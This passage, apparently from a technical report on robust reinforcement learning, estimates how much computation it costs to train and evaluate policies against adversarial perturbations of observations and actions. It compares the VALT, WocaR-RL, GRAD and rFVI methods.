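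The VALT study trained fewer attackers. It used about seventy PPO runs to find the strongest one, plus four SAC runs for each of two attack types. Seventy PPO runs would take about 45 CPU-hours at Andam and colleagues' average for PPO-trained attackers. It is unclear how much weaker the smaller search is, because nobody has reported how the lowest return falls as the number of attackers grows.

### What the second channel adds

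With gradient search, perturbing actions as well as observations can add almost no computation. The earlier count of 200 million passes assumed that the program searches the two channels in turn, as SAJA does, but it could search both at once. The harm depends on the executed action, π(s + δ) + η, so backpropagating to δ also produces the gradient with respect to η. Ten joint steps per environment step need 100 million passes, the same as an attack on observations alone. The joint search may need a few more steps to converge, but it uses fewer passes than searching the channels in turn as long as it needs fewer than 20 steps.

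If a method already attacks observations, attacking actions too adds very little computation. If it attacks only actions, adding observation attacks roughly doubles the computation when the policy and critic networks are the same size, because every gradient then has to pass through both.

rFVI shows the same asymmetry. The action perturbation reuses a vector that the controller has already computed, while the observation perturbation also needs the slopes of the dynamics.

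WocaR-RL could cover both observation and action perturbations by searching a larger box of actions. It would widen the box by ε_a in both directions along each action dimension, then run the same 50 gradient steps. Liang and colleagues describe an extension of WocaR-RL to action attacks, but their experiments cover only observation attacks.

Liang and colleagues argue that training a learned adversary to attack both observations and actions is no more complex in GRAD, because the two attacks share a direction. The computing time probably grows little too. An adversary that attacks observations already has to search for a false reading at every step, and shifting the action as well takes one addition. GRAD takes about as long to train against observation attacks as against action attacks, so the search can't account for most of the training time. Training against both should therefore also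 take about 20 or 40 hours, unless the larger game needs more rounds to converge.

If observations and actions each have a separate adversary, and each adversary trains for 10 million environment steps while the other stays fixed, the total including the agent's own steps rises from 20 million to 30 million. Training both adversaries in the same episodes avoids the extra steps, but each then has to learn while the other keeps changing. In a population, the payoff table would gain a third dimension. Ten agents, ten observation adversaries and ten action adversaries form 1,000 combinations instead of 100, so filling the table in the earlier example would take 20 million environment steps, twice as many as GRAD uses for all its training on the easier tasks.

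The second channel adds most to the compute needed for testing. At Andam and colleagues' rate, separate sweeps for observation, action and joint attacks would take 4,146 CPU-hours for one policy on one task. Measuring how the return falls as the budgets grow takes even more. Testing five strengths requires five sweeps on one channel, but 25 if the evaluator tests every pair of budgets. Those 25 sweeps would take 34,550 CPU-hours for a single policy, more than Andam and colleagues used for all eight methods and three tasks.
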